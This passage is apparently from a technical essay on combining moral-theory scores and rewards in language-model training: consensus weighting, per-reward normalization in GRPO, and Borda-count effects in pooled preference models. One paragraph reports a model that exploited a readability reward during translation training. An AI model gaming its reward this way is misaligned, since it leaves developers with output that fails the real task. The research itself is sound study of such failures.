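To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that rated every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. In a simple average, the random ratings matched the combined verdict more closely than any real model's did. The fake model barely affected their own method. Unequal spreads again explain why the average failed. Random ratings of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with only about 0.13 to 0.16 for the real models' ratings within each kind of case.

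Yuan and colleagues distinguish a plausible minority view from poor performance, which they describe as systematic divergence that probably reflects a misunderstanding. They measured agreement with the consensus by an F1 score from 0 to 100. Llama 2 13B, an older open model, scored 38 for deontology and 42 for utilitarianism, compared with 79 and 78 for GPT-4o-mini. Adjusting its internal representations of the names of these theories raised its scores to 59 and 50. In a group of four Llama models that hardly agreed, the same adjustment lowered the weakest model's scores. Yuan and colleagues see this as a virtue because the method does not produce a consensus where none exists.

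The improvement shows that training can move a model's ratings towards the majority's, but not that the majority applied the theory correctly. The method also gives each model a single reliability estimate across all five standards. Llama 2 13B scored 75 for justice, so the pooled estimate probably gives its deontological ratings too much influence.

Models tuned to the same theory can also disagree for moral reasons. One deontological model may treat promises as absolute, while another weighs them against a duty to prevent harm. A developer can check whether a dissenting model gets clear cases right and whether it gives the same verdict when the prompt is reworded. If it passes both tests, its dissent is more likely to reflect a different version of the theory than an error, and the developer could give that version its own credence.

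In the merged ratings, justice and virtue had the highest correlation of any pair (0.83), and deontology and utilitarianism had the lowest (0.55). If a developer weighted these standards by agreement, justice and virtue would raise each other's weight, and a standard whose ratings matched the rest less closely would lose influence because of its content. It would be safer to merge several models within each theory, weighting them by reliability, and then combine the theories, weighting them by stated credence.

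### Normalizing rewards in training

Training can change the theories' weights permanently. A developer who normalizes scores at decision time can later recompute the verdict with different credences, but training on a combined reward leaves a single model without separate scores. In GRPO, adding the rewards before standardizing them lets the reward with the largest spread dominate. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, notes that this can happen even when the stated objective gives the other rewards substantial weight.

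In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify another fault. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and one answer scores 0 on both. Standardizing the totals gives −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both, so satisfying both counts no more than satisfying one. Liu and colleagues instead standardize each reward before adding them, which gives ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for two. They then rescale the sums across a larger batch to keep the training signal stable.

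With two answers, this is the vote that every narrow rule produces with two options.

Liu and colleagues also claim an advantage in a case with three answers, where one reward gives 1, 1 and 0 and the other gives 0, 0 and 1. The totals are equal, so the usual method gives the model nothing to learn from. But the second reward is 1 minus the first, so their standardized values are opposites and also add to zero when the weights are equal. No normalization can settle a complete conflict between two equally weighted rewards.

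In experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, the new method consistently beat the usual one. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the gain in accuracy was up to 6.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and up to 2.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and more answers stayed within the length limit. In the mathematics task, the usual method's accuracy reward began to fall after about 400 training steps.

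Ichihara and colleagues, who also standardize each reward separately, found a larger effect when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese. Before training, 14.7 per cent of its output was not in Chinese. Training with the usual method raised this to 68.7 per cent, because the model learned to exploit the readability reward. Training with separate normalization lowered it to 5.6 per cent. Adding a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2 per cent with the usual method and 0.6 per cent with separate normalization, so repairing the faulty reward removed most of the difference between the methods.

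All these experiments use general rewards, and moral theories conflict more than many of those do. For two rewards with a correlation of ρ, the formula in Ichihara and colleagues gives each a correlation with the training signal of

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

This is 0.71 if the rewards are unrelated and 0.49 if their correlation is −0.51, as it is for the utilitarian and deontological scores in the four-option example. The theories have equal influence in both cases, but each has less in the second.

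Ichihara and colleagues also trained Qwen on two conflicting rewards, one from a model that tends to prefer long answers and one for matching a reference length. The usual method raised the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalizing each reward separately left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the best outcome when both rewards matter. A developer who trained a model on two conflicting theories might likewise find that the model had hardly changed.

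Equal influence on the training signal also doesn't ensure equal results. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the stated weights. An and Du's small model learned utilitarian choices readily but made no progress on virtue ethics, so training it on both with equal weights would probably produce a nearly utilitarian model.

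Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In a moral system, the developer could apply this by rewarding beneficial answers only if the deontological model scored them as permissible. This resembles lexical priority and is open to the same charge of fanaticism.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle movements, gives a reason not to normalize rewards by dividing by a group's standard deviation, which is that doing so gives more weight to groups in which little is at stake. This can distort training when a designer has made some rewards large because they matter more. The paper discusses normalizing the total reward, but the problem is at least as serious when each reward is normalized separately, because a collision penalty would then count no more than a comfort bonus.

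Variance normalization gives a prohibition more force when fewer answers violate it, so its force also changes during training as the model learns to obey it. In a group of eight answers, the gap between an honest answer and a lie grows from 2 standard deviations when four are lies to about 3 when only one is. If none are lies, the prohibition has no effect on that group.

A fixed scale avoids some of this. Ichihara and colleagues calculated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from an earlier collection of translations, and used those figures throughout training. Neither this method nor recalculating the figures for each group let one reward take over, though recalculating did slightly better. They infer that the rewards need a reasonable scale, but that the developer need not recompute it for every group. However, the means and standard deviations differed between collections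 of text, which made training with fixed figures less stable, so the choice of reference set matters here too.

### Preferences pooled from people who judge by different theories

Many developers fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, each of whom says which of two answers is better, rather than training separate models for separate theories. If some people judge by consequences and others by rules, and the data don't record who used which standard, the reward model still has to combine the theories. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the usual training method does this by Borda count.

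The proof is short. The usual loss is the one that Hendrycks and colleagues used for utilitarian rankings, −log σ(U(*a*) − U(*b*)), where *a* is the preferred option. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, with indifference counted as half. If the data contain every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when, for every option *a*,

Σ_b σ(U(*a*) − U(*b*)) = Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*)

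The right-hand side adds up the option's shares of support against each alternative, so it ranks the options in the same order as credence-weighted Borda scores. The left-hand side rises with U(*a*), so the reward model gives the same ranking.

In the four-option example, suppose half the labellers are utilitarians and half are deontologists. The totals on the right-hand side are 1.75 for the helpful lie, 2.25 for the truthful offer, 1.75 for silence and 0.25 for the pointless lie. The reward model therefore ranks the truthful offer first, with the helpful lie and silence tied, as Borda scores did. The developer has chosen a normalization without knowing it, and the credences are the shares of utilitarians and deontologists among whoever did the labelling.

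The pooled model also shares the Borda count's weaknesses, including sensitivity to near-duplicate options. If the developer adds comparisons that involve the three weaker lies, the original lie moves ahead of the truth.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution can be a sign that people are judging the answer by different standards. To set the credences herself, the developer would also have to record which standard each person used. She could then fit a separate model to each theory's comparisons and choose how to scale the models' scores.
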